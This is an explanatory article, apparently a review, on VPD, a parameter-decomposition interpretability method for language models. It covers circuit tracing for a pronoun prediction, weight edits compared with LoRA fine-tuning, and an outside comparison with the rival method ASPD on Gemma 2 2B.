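A more selective query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It responds to the verb in "she is" but usually has no causal importance there. It is causally important in "it is" and "there is" because two key subcomponents respond to words like "it" and "there". Together, these subcomponents detect such phrases only crudely, and a verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

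These examples explain what the transcoder circuits left unexplained. The removal experiment is much stronger evidence than the presence of subcomponents' weights in several heads, because VPD's design makes that likely. VPD also depends on mechanisms being in use at different times. One of its developers has said that it would have trouble separating several circuits in the same layer if the model used all of them on every token.

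### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced individual predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They looked for the subcomponents needed for this prediction in two ways. One method used random and adversarial masks, and the other removed all subcomponents except those with high enough importance.

| | Simple removal | Random and adversarial masks |
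|---|---|---|
| Subcomponents kept | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with the importances as masks | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability of "her" under adversarial masks | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Some of the six subcomponents carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. Others detect the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun. Removing one of the attention subcomponents from the original model changes its top prediction to "his", so this path does affect the prediction. But the six don't suppress other computations that favour different words, so adversarial masks can defeat them.

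A small circuit can reproduce the full model's prediction, even with higher confidence, and still leave out most of the relevant computation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that this problem affects many methods that look for circuits by removing components without an adversarial search.

The larger graph is more robust but hard to read, and the researchers didn't try to explain all of it. Its arrows show gradient-based estimates of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on this prompt, but not how the second computes its response from all its inputs. Nobody could run the graph by itself to get the answer. The researchers therefore consider their account of the computation incomplete, particularly where many subcomponents meet at the same MLP neurons.

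### Changing every emoticon

If VPD's parts are pieces of the weights, researchers should be able to edit them directly. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer's MLP that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write vector so that the model would predict "o" next and turn every emoticon into a surprised face. If $\hat u_o$ is the unit vector that promotes "o" and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit, the new matrix is

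$$W' = W - (u_c + \alpha\,\hat u_o)\,v_c^{\top}.$$

This replaces the old write vector with $-\alpha\hat u_o$. The minus sign is correct because $v_c\cdot x$ is negative when this subcomponent fires on an emoticon.

They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. The goal was to make "o" likely after emoticon characters while changing other predictions as little as possible.

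| LoRA training examples | Side effects within 20 tokens of the emoticon | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA did better | the manual edit did better |
| 947 | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

The manual edit needs no training examples of its own, but it doesn't beat fine-tuning when there is plenty of data. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges this but takes the edit as evidence that VPD identifies real mechanisms. That is fair for this subcomponent, although the researchers chose the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons, and they didn't test whether an edit based on a neuron or a transcoder latent would work as well.

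In a later informal experiment, one of VPD's developers made the same model unable to predict German by changing the strength of a single subcomponent. Four tokens of German text were enough to fit this one number with little harm to English, while LoRA needed 32. The edit also spared French and Spanish, which LoRA damaged, but it harmed Italian, apparently because the subcomponent was not purely German. The developer noted that the four-token count understates the German text used, since the decomposition had already used some. When a reader asked whether an SAE could have done the same, the developer replied that a fair comparison would be hard to design.

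### An outside test on larger models

Cao and colleagues also compared VPD with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), on single matrices from the three language models in their editing experiments. ASPD uses one set of sparse latents both to reconstruct activations and to switch pieces of a weight matrix on and off. It also learns to match the matrix's own output, whereas VPD learns from the model's final output.

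On a matrix halfway through Gemma 2 2B, VPD scored 0.20 on intruder detection, the same as guessing, while ASPD scored 0.62. VPD's subcomponents also tended to fire on the same tokens, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. Adding the matrix's own output to VPD's training objective improved both results, but VPD still did worse than ASPD. This suggests that the final output may be too distant a signal for training subcomponents in the middle of a deep model.

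Cao and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, as VPD's developers were when they trained transcoders. VPD is also sensitive to its settings, and its developers say that several of them usually need retuning for a new model. A score at chance level could therefore result from poor tuning or from a limit of the method. Still, the good interpretability scores on the 67-million-parameter model are not evidence that VPD will work as well on models many times larger.
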